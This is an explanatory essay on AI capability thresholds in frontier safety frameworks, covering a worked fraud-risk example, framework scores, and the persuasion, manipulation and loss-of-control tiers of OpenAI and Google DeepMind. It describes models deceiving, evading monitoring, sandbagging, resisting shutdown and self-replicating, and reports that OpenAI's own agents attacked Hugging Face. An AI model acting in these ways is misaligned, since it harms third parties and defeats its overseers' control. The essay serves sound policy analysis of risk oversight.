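# Capability thresholds for dangerous AI abilities other than hacking

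## What a capability threshold is and what it triggers

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model. Once a model reaches that level, its developer must put specified safeguards in place before training it further, using it widely in-house or releasing it. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its users, restricting access, or protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft.

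Companies publish their thresholds in policies usually called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable current models. The first appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. California law now requires large developers to publish one, and the EU's Code of Practice has a similar requirement for its signatories. OpenAI's threshold for biology and chemistry is typical. A model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, relative to the tools of 2021. This difference is usually called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already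 had.

### One model, from threat to decision

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Larch and worries that criminals will use it for investment fraud by text message. Larch and all its numbers are invented, but Meta does count large-scale fraud among the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, in a passage that METR reproduces.

The developer begins with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an ability would lead to a particular harm. In this one a stranger has to answer the first message, stay in contact for some weeks and then send money. Criminals can already buy phone numbers and launder payments. What they lack is thousands of patient and plausible correspondents, and Larch could supply those. So the developer puts the threshold on that ability: Larch, working alone, gets money out of 0.25% of the people it contacts. (The calculation behind 0.25% comes further down.)

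The developer then tests the model on 10,000 volunteers with play money, since nobody may defraud the public for research. The play money is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the harm the developer actually cares about. The testers also work on elicitation, which means bringing out the most the model can do. They switch off its refusals, try many prompts and give it tools that a criminal would have. Of the 10,000 volunteers, 1,000 reply, 100 of those keep talking, and 15 of those pay. The overall success rate is 10% × 10% × 15%, or 0.15%, so doubling the chance at any one step would double the overall rate.

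Larch is below the threshold but above the early warning level, the lower test result (here 0.1%) at which the developer starts preparing safeguards so that they are ready in time. The gap between a measured result and the threshold is the safety margin. Larch's true margin may be smaller than the measured one, because 15 successes in 10,000 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 0.08% to 0.25%. People may also find better prompts after release. For this reason, OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

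The developer must still decide whether to release Larch. One company would release it now and finish the safeguards before the next model. A more cautious one would take the upper end of the range as the result and hold Larch back until the safeguards work. Many companies also divide their thresholds into tiers, each with its own safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model at the "High" tier needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" tier also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

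### Limits on ability and limits on risk

To justify choosing 0.25% rather than 2%, the developer needs a risk threshold, which is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it accepts, whatever the model's abilities. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the general form: a model may add at most Y percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals use it to do X dollars' worth of damage. They distinguish capability and risk thresholds from compute thresholds, such as the EU AI Act's line at 10^25 training operations. They would use compute thresholds only as a first filter, because computing power is an even weaker guide to harm than capability is.

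They argue for risk thresholds because society cares about harm and because a common unit allows comparison. Without one, a company may set its persuasion threshold at a far higher level of risk than its autonomy threshold without noticing. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a model's risk is acceptable after spending heavily to build it.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do, but governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A company that wants to release a model can also understate the risk, and Koessler and colleagues suggest assigning different steps of the threat model to different assessors to make that harder. It is also unclear how much risk is acceptable. One survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that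 regulators' limits on the annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because tests of ability are much less uncertain than estimates of harm. This seems right as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on how well the risk thresholds are used to set the capability thresholds. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether an ability *could* cause large-scale harm and left out how likely that was. They warn that this can make thresholds too strict, for example where malicious actors have no access to the model, but it can equally make them too lax.

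### Working backwards from an accepted harm

The middle step can be written as a product:

expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × damage per success × share of attempts that safeguards miss

Fix the harm at the accepted level, solve for the chance of success, and the result is the capability threshold:

threshold = accepted harm ÷ (attempts × damage × share missed)

Larch's developer accepts $50 million a year in added losses. It counts only added losses because fraud existed before Larch. Koessler and colleagues would measure the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. The developer expects two million added attempts a year, with each success causing $10,000 in losses. Without safeguards, all the attempts get through, so the threshold is a success rate of $50 million ÷ (2 million × $10,000), or 0.25%.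 Safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten would raise the threshold to 2.5%. The developer can therefore set two tiers, requiring such safeguards above 0.25% and better ones above 2.5%.

Now the developer cuts its prices, and attempts rise fivefold. Later, the banks start delaying large first payments and recover four-fifths of the stolen money. Larch is unchanged throughout, still at 0.15%.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Attempts a year | Damage per success | Share missed | Threshold | Expected harm from Larch |
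|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release, no safeguards | 2 million | $10,000 | 100% | 0.25% | $30 million |
| After the price cut | 10 million | $10,000 | 100% | 0.05% | $150 million |
| After the price cut, with safeguards | 10 million | $10,000 | 10% | 0.5% | $15 million |
| After the banks act, no safeguards | 10 million | $2,000 | 100% | 0.25% | $30 million |

The price cut alone raises the harm from Larch to three times the accepted level, and retesting the model would not detect the increase because its ability has not changed. Theft of the weights would have a similar effect, since a thief can run the model without any monitoring, which returns the share that monitoring misses to 100%.

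Researchers have begun to do this with real data. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues multiply the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. They choose scenarios, break them into these factors and estimate each factor without AI. Experts then judge how much a given benchmark score would change each estimate, and a simulation combines the answers into a range. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues subtract the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it, and apply a multiplier for how the model is released. The multiplier is 1 for a model the public can use through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for published weights, which anyone can copy and retrain.

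The results are not yet reliable enough to set a threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion study to Murray and colleagues' work, covers nine hacking scenarios. In seven of them, the models indicated more risk with AI than without, and none of the four factors accounted for most of the increase. If that holds, a test of success rates captures only part of the risk AI adds. The study advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Anterola and colleagues call their parameter values illustrative, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to produce a number. Even for cybercrime, their baseline of $500 billion a year has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A tenfold error in attempts or damage moves the threshold tenfold. For now, the calculation is most useful for showing which guess a threshold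 depends on.

### Who has thresholds

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six of the Seoul signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, as having published none. METR counted nine elements across the twelve documents.

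| Element | Companies, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on release and use | 12 |
| Accountability (internal or outside oversight) | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 |

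Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA are the three companies without capability thresholds. The most common threat models are biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Self-replication and persuasion appear in only a few frameworks.

Companies use capability thresholds to make quite different commitments. Magic, a small coding-model company, used a score of 50% on a public programming benchmark as the trigger to start building its dangerous-capability tests. xAI will release a model if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, which limits how many get past its safeguards rather than how capable the model is. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

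### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve for the research organisation SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers finding risks and modelling how they lead to harm. Risk analysis covers accepted levels of risk and the thresholds that follow from them. Risk treatment covers safeguards and whether they keep working. Governance covers who decides, who checks and what the public learns. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, giving less credit for "we may" than for "we will".

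| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
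| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median score is 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting provisions that others already have. On risk analysis, the group of criteria that matters most for thresholds, the same approach would reach only 39%. No company states the risk it accepts as a combination of probability and severity. Eight of the twelve companies score 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds, typically because they write "meaningful uplift" without saying how much is meaningful. Ten score 10% or less on tracking changes outside the model, such as what attackers can do, the kind of change that caught Larch's developer unprepared. In Koessler and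 colleagues' terms, companies have adopted capability thresholds without first defining the risk thresholds that were supposed to inform them.

These grades measure documents, so a company with good practices but terse documents scores badly, and a threshold set far too high can still score well. The benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who is also an author of the grading paper. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose the G42 connection and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores. They graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but version 3, from February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally.

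### Why hacking is easier to test

Larch's test took 10,000 people and several weeks, and parting with play money is a poor stand-in for parting with savings. A hacking test needs no human subjects. The tester builds a practice network, hides a file at the far end and has a program check whether the model retrieved it. Repeating the test takes little more than computing time. Anterola and colleagues rely on one such practice range, a simulated corporate network with 32 steps from entry to goal. They consider it the best public proxy for this kind of ability, though not a direct estimate of success in real crime.

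Hacking also leaves records. The FBI's internet crime centre logged 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, which gives a lower bound on the total. Murray and colleagues began with hacking partly because its harm is relatively easy to count.

No program can verify that a person has changed their mind, so researchers studying persuasion have to ask people, and volunteers who know they are in a study may not behave as they would at home. A program can check only part of self-replication. It can confirm that a copy of the model is running on a new server, but the model would also have to earn the money to rent that server and pass the provider's identity checks. Those steps involve outside companies, and a tester cannot carry them out for real without risking an escape.

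## OpenAI's persuasion category and why it was dropped

OpenAI tried to set a threshold for persuasion despite these difficulties. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, included persuasion as one of four tracked categories, alongside hacking, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company removed the persuasion category sixteen months later.

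OpenAI defined persuasion as convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them, and it rated models by the level of human persuasion they could match. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. A model could produce persuasive content up to its level at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for the line | What the level allowed |
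|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect | Release |
| Medium | Match typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable outlet or a talk with a randomly chosen person | Like hiring a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams | Release |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections | Further development, but no release |
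| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | Neither |

The last column applies to a model's rating with its safeguards in place. OpenAI also rated each model without safeguards, and that rating had separate consequences. If a model rated high without safeguards, OpenAI (2023) promised to protect it better against theft. It could still release the model if safeguards, such as restricting access to trusted customers, lowered the rating to medium. If a model rated critical without safeguards, OpenAI would continue work that improved safety but would not make the model more capable unless it was reasonably sure this was safe. It also wanted dependable evidence that such a model would not start critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

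The gap between medium and high is very large. Medium covers an ordinary newspaper columnist, while high begins at someone who can change the direction of a country, which OpenAI never defined further. It mentioned "typical scams" under medium, so a model like Larch, the invented fraud model, could have reached medium and been sold without new safeguards. OpenAI called its levels speculative at the time. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the document but found it vague in several places and thought the critical thresholds were all too high.

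### How OpenAI rated its models

OpenAI tested how well GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, could change people's opinions. The *GPT-4o System Card*, the report OpenAI published with the model on its tests, risks and safeguards, describes the experiments. In the text experiments, participants read articles by GPT-4o or chatted with it about selected political topics, and OpenAI compared the effect on their opinions with that of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o did no better than the professionals overall, but it beat them in three of twelve comparisons.

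To test GPT-4o's voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Participants listened to an audio clip from GPT-4o or a human, or had a conversation with one of them, and OpenAI measured the shift in their hypothetical party preference. GPT-4o's clips were 78% as effective as the human clips, and its conversations were 65% as effective as the human ones. A week later, the effect was 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips. OpenAI then played participants audio in favour of the opposing side to limit any lasting influence.

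OpenAI set its cut-offs before it ran the experiments, and used them to rate GPT-4o's persuasion low for voice and just inside medium for text. The model rated low in every other category, but its overall rating was its highest single rating, so persuasion alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model. These are the best persuasion tests OpenAI published under the framework, because they used human subjects, a human comparison and, for voice, a follow-up. But they compared GPT-4o with professional articles and ordinary conversations, which is the medium standard, so even a much better result would not have shown whether a model had reached high.

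OpenAI tested o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the models after it with three tests that were easier to repeat. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, on an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, describes the tests most fully.

The ChangeMyView test is named after a Reddit forum with four million members, where people post an opinion and reward any reply that changes their mind. OpenAI collected existing posts and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human graders scored each reply from 1 to 5. OpenAI used 3,000 of these gradings to calculate the chance that a randomly chosen model reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one, and treated that chance as a percentile. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, reached only the 38th percentile. Kowatek's *OpenAI used this subreddit to test AI persuasion*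 reproduces a passage in which OpenAI places GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini (a smaller reasoning model) between the 80th and 90th percentiles. Deep research scored in the same range.

OpenAI was watching for scores above the 95th percentile, which it would have taken as a sign that a model was far more persuasive than humans. That was sensible, but the graders did not have to hold the opinion being challenged, so the test measures how persuasive a reply looks to an onlooker. The test had also stopped distinguishing between successive models.

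The other two tests are games between AI models. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100 and been told to be rational with it. In MakeMeSay, the model under test has to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword. It loses if GPT-4o can guess the word afterwards, and it breaks the rules if it says the word first.

The top-ranked model depended on the measure. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of its conversations, the highest rate of any model, partly by asking for "just $2 or $3". Deep research got one in only 36% but extracted 21% of all the money on offer, the highest share. It averaged roughly $58 per payment, compared with less than $37 for GPT-4.5. At MakeMeSay, GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time, o3-mini 62% and deep research 24%, which was worse than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 would therefore have been the first to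 cross a threshold based on payment rate or MakeMeSay wins, but deep research would have been the first to cross one based on money extracted.

The tests also have an elicitation problem. OpenAI tested only the finished versions, reasoning that they do not refuse these tasks and therefore show the most the model can do. But in discussing MakeMePay, it also noted that safeguards may reduce a model's capacity for manipulation, so a model that does not refuse can still perform below its full ability.

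OpenAI rated deep research, GPT-4.5 and o3-mini medium for persuasion. It also released o1, so under its own rule o1's rating with safeguards cannot have been above medium. The *o3-mini System Card* still mentions two persuasion evaluations with humans. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reported only the two games, in which the model persuaded another chatbot rather than a person.

OpenAI justified the persuasion rating for deep research partly by the model's price. The model writes impressive arguments, but it is slow and expensive, and someone planning a mass campaign would prefer a cheaper one. This is a fair point about risk, but it fits poorly with the 2023 definition, which assumed that a model could produce anything within its ability at almost no cost.

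In both cards, OpenAI added that it was reconsidering its approach. Real persuasion also depends on how someone personalises the content, distributes it and presents it over time, and the influence operations OpenAI had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance. The three tests measure none of these factors. For a short while, these doubts also seemed to be keeping deep research out of OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build on its models. According to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*, OpenAI then said it had worded the document incorrectly and that the two matters were separate.

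### What changed in April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a stricter test for which abilities OpenAI tracks. The risk an ability creates must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Severe means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Three categories met the test: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also kept the high and critical levels but dropped low and medium, which it said had played no operational part in the work.

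OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework entirely. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists how the company would handle the risk instead: through the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave; through usage rules that restrict political campaigning and lobbying; and through investigations of misuse, including influence operations. Beyond its own products, OpenAI pointed to its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which works on labelling the origin of digital content, and to its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

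Most of these measures existed before, and they may well do more against a troll farm than a rating did. But dropping the category removed the link between a test result and a release decision. OpenAI promises to publish evaluations for each tracked category at major releases, so it no longer has to report on persuasion, and no persuasion score can block a model's release under the framework. This had little effect at the time, because no released model had been rated above medium, but it matters more for later models.

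Unlike persuasion, self-replication stayed in OpenAI's framework. In 2023 it was part of the model autonomy category, and a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction was rated critical, which meant no further development without sufficient safeguards. In version 2, OpenAI split model autonomy into three. Self-improvement became a tracked category. A model reaches its high tier if the model's effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Long-range autonomy and self-replication became research categories, a new group for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the five criteria. The group also includes sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

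OpenAI calls the self-replication category "autonomous replication and adaptation". It covers the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, without help from any ability that OpenAI already tracks. OpenAI demoted it to a research category because the threat models were not mature enough. OpenAI commits to developing the threat model and better tests for each research category, and the response it lists for self-replication is to make it a tracked category. Until that happens, the earlier commitment to stop at a given level of ability no longer applies.

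Some other changes affect every category. In 2023, OpenAI judged safeguards by rerunning the same ability tests on the protected model. It now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately, which seems a clear improvement. The commitment to outside scrutiny is weaker, however. The 2023 version promised that independent third parties would audit the evaluations, while version 2 offers outside testing where OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and where it is "available and feasible". OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

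### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI explained the removal in a single paragraph. It believes that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and says that persuasion does not fit the criteria, referring to the definition of severe harm. It did not publish an assessment of persuasion on each criterion, but its documents contain most of the material for one.

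A risk counts as plausible if we can identify how the ability could lead to severe harm. In 2023, OpenAI sketched several such paths for persuasion, through elections, scams and the extraction of secrets. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", as quoted in The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*. Influence operations on OpenAI's platform show that people are trying to use AI for persuasion. However, OpenAI traced the paths only as far as outcomes such as a swayed election, not to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions in losses. Persuasion probably meets the plausibility criterion, but its threat model is less developed than biology's.

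OpenAI's case is strongest on measurability, which requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. A chatbot's willingness to hand over imaginary dollars is very weak evidence about an election, and OpenAI had acknowledged this limitation of its tests before it dropped the category. But OpenAI had already run a better test. The GPT-4o experiments measured changes of opinion in real people against cut-offs set in advance, and Google DeepMind has since built its own manipulation threshold around large experiments of that kind. Such experiments are slow and expensive, so they don't suit a company that wants automated tests it can run at every release. However, OpenAI also relies on proxies in biology, with occasional deeper studies to check them, and it could have treated persuasion the same way.

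OpenAI cited severity as its reason for dropping the category. Fraud would have to grow a great deal to meet the bar. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses from all kinds of internet crime in 2024, and doubling that would add less than a tenth of $200 billion, although many losses go unrecorded. Damage to an election doesn't count at all, because it has no death toll and no agreed dollar value. This is arguably a defect in the definition, since a stolen election in a large country seems to me at least as bad as some events that would qualify.

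OpenAI included persuasion in 2023 even though its bar for harm was nearly the same as in the second version. It defined a catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. OpenAI probably dropped persuasion because it changed how it chose which abilities to list. The first version was meant to contain the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe OpenAI could reasonably envision, so an ability qualified if it could contribute to a disaster. A model trying to steal its own weights, or a criminal seeking a laboratory's password, may need to persuade someone to help. For the second version, OpenAI considered whether persuasion would cause the disaster itself. That version still partly covers persuasion under long-range autonomy, whose definition includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed".

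OpenAI counts a risk as net new if nobody could have brought about the same outcome with the tools of 2021 "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Persuasion can therefore qualify even though propaganda and confidence tricks are ancient. Low cost was the whole basis of the 2023 category, and a small group that can afford a million patient, tailored conversations can do what previously took a large organisation's budget. I would count this criterion as met, at least for models that are cheap to run.

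The last criterion requires that the harm either be felt immediately or have no feasible remedy. Persuasion usually works slowly, which leaves time to expose a campaign and answer it. The GPT-4o voice results also suggest that persuasion does not meet the criterion, since the effect had almost disappeared after a week. However, they come from a single exposure and are weak evidence about months of contact with a companion chatbot. Some harm from persuasion is also hard to undo. Few countries rerun an election because voters were misled, and fraud victims seldom recover their money. The criterion also favours sudden disasters, so an ability that does its damage gradually will tend not to meet it, however large the total harm.

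On balance, OpenAI had a decent case for taking persuasion off the tracked list in 2025, mainly because its tests were poor and its threat models were incomplete. It had a much weaker case for leaving persuasion out of the research categories, which cover abilities that don't meet the criteria for tracking but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm". OpenAI included self-replication there even though it considered the threat model immature.

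### How manipulation came back through law

By contrast, the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to assess the risks of harmful manipulation and loss of control, even if those risks don't meet a company's own criteria. It also asks for measurable tiers, so that a company can tell from evidence which tier its model is in, and for a safety margin in judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

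California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, works mainly through disclosure. It requires a framework documenting how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. An incident counts as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The act also covers models that evade their developer's control, but it does not mention manipulation.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to both laws. It is the framework that California requires and the public summary of the fuller one that OpenAI keeps under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains in place as the company's own policy. The new document covers four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It uses California's threshold for severe harm, which in dollar terms is less than a hundredth of the threshold that persuasion had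 failed to meet a year earlier. But OpenAI applies the new threshold to damage from a single incident, and it is unclear whether ten thousand small frauds by the same model would count as one incident.

OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It sets three risk tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, with descriptions and examples. It sets none for manipulation, but calls its approach exploratory in a short paragraph and warns that "this risk tier" may change substantially. It also estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, but not yet of manipulation.

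This appears to fall short of the measurable tiers called for in the Code. The fuller framework behind the public summary may contain more, but outsiders cannot check. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with these risks better than testing before it. This is fairly convincing for influence operations, because a campaign shows up as a pattern across many accounts and weeks, which no test of a single conversation would reveal. But monitoring can detect a campaign only after it has started, and OpenAI cannot monitor a stolen copy of the model. Nor can OpenAI use monitoring to learn before release that its next model is much more persuasive than the last.

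Loss of control received proper tiers, at least in form.

| Tier | Ability | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but below the level of human experts | Deceives only in narrow situations, with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Broadly equals a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade detection by a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
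| 3 | Beats the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

One tier 3 example is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This is close to self-replication, which OpenAI had moved to its research categories, so this ability is also back on a tiered list because of the law.

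The tiers would be difficult to apply. Each combines general ability with skill at concealment, and a model could easily have one without the other. A system that outperforms every expert but hides nothing doesn't clearly fit any tier. The top tier is even harder to apply because a model qualifies partly by being too stealthy for monitoring to catch, so a tester who finds no sign of evasion cannot tell whether the model is harmless or has already reached that tier. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory as well, except for the risks from self-improvement.

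The safety margin helps a little with this. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. If OpenAI applied this rule strictly to loss of control, it would place a model in tier 3 as soon as it lost confidence in its monitoring. But the tier table doesn't list separate safeguards for each tier. The same general rule covers all the risks. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures bring it down to an acceptable level. OpenAI has set no tiers for manipulation and given no estimate of its probability or severity, and it has not indicated what level of that risk it would accept.

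In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI was responding to an attack by its own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was unrelated to persuasion.

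## Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the threshold as part of the framework's third version, which followed versions published in May 2024 and February 2025. The threshold builds on the company's earlier research into how AI manipulates people.

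Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, it identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum ability it would need to do so. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in its interactions with people, and this would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google labels the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially, but the April 2026 version keeps the same wording.

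### What the definition requires

To meet the definition, a model has to change both people's beliefs and their behaviour. A chatbot that changed people's opinions on farm subsidies but not their actions would not count. The word "systematically" presumably excludes a few lucky successes, and "substantially" presumably excludes shifts of a point or two on an opinion scale, but Google gives no figure for either. The change also has to result from direct interaction with the model. Using Gemini to write ten thousand misleading posts for other people to read therefore seems to fall outside the definition, although OpenAI's old category covered that case.

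The framework does not list high-stakes contexts. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company focused on the domains where its experts considered severe harm most likely. Its published experiments cover public policy, finance and health. Google also gives no figure for "severe", whereas OpenAI specifies a number of deaths and a dollar amount.

Google is clearer about "additional", which means beyond the harm that would occur in a world without generative AI. The comparison is therefore with what a fraudster or a political campaign could do with human staff and older software. This is sensible because a company that compared each model only with the previous one could approve a long series of small increases in risk. But Google partly weakens this standard when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release, because it may take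 into account that another company's public model is just as capable and less well protected.

This threshold is close to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm. Like Larch, the invented fraud model, Gemini could cross it without any change in its abilities, for example if Google offered it free to a billion more people.

Judging a model by the harm it could do can also keep it below a threshold, as happened with Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold, Google's name for an early warning level. Google then revised its method to give more weight to real-world harm. Under the revised method, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions. Google kept the safeguards in place as a precaution.

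### Tracked levels and the safeguards behind each level

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced a lower threshold, the tracked capability level, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set only two. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use facts about its own deployment. Manipulation has no tracked level, though Google may add more levels as its threat models develop.

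| | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Significant but not severe | Severe |
| Areas | Weapons as above; stealth and situational awareness | Weapons as above; hacking; manipulation; AI research |
| Before outside release | Safeguards, an assessment of the remaining risk, and internal approval | The same, plus a safety case |
| Protection of weights | Whatever Google judges adequate | A recommended security level, or other protection that Google judges adequate |
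| Use inside Google | For stealth, further safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable | For AI research, approval and a safety case for high-risk uses |

Version 3.0 of the framework already described the stealth level in almost the same words, but as a critical level, and only as an illustration without binding criteria. In version 3.1, Google moved it down to the tracked tier and attached duties to it, including periodic risk assessments. Google also removed a more advanced level, for models that might undermine human control even while Google monitors their reasoning.

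If a Gemini model reached the manipulation level, Google would have to develop and test safeguards such as refusal training, account monitoring and user verification. It would also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body would have to approve it before Google released the model externally. Google could keep developing the model and using it in-house in the meantime, because the misuse safeguards apply only to external release.

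Google recommends security level 2+ for the model's weights, up from level 2 in 2025. The scale comes from RAND, a research institute, and the plus sign means extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google recommends nothing stricter because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. Under OpenAI's criteria, slow harm is a reason not to track an ability at all. Google tracks manipulation but accepts lighter security, which seems a better response to slow harm.

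The missing tracked level leaves a gap, because a model that could cause a large wave of fraud would trigger no dedicated response if Google did not consider the wave severe. Google would still have the alert threshold. When a model crosses it, the company estimates how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but Google may instead move the alert threshold if it finds that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable.

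### Where Google has placed its models

By Google's own assessment, no Gemini model had reached its threshold for harmful manipulation as of August 2026. The most detailed account of this testing covers Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. Google recruited 610 people in the UK through an online platform. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google compared the two groups' changes in opinion and their willingness to sign a petition or give money.

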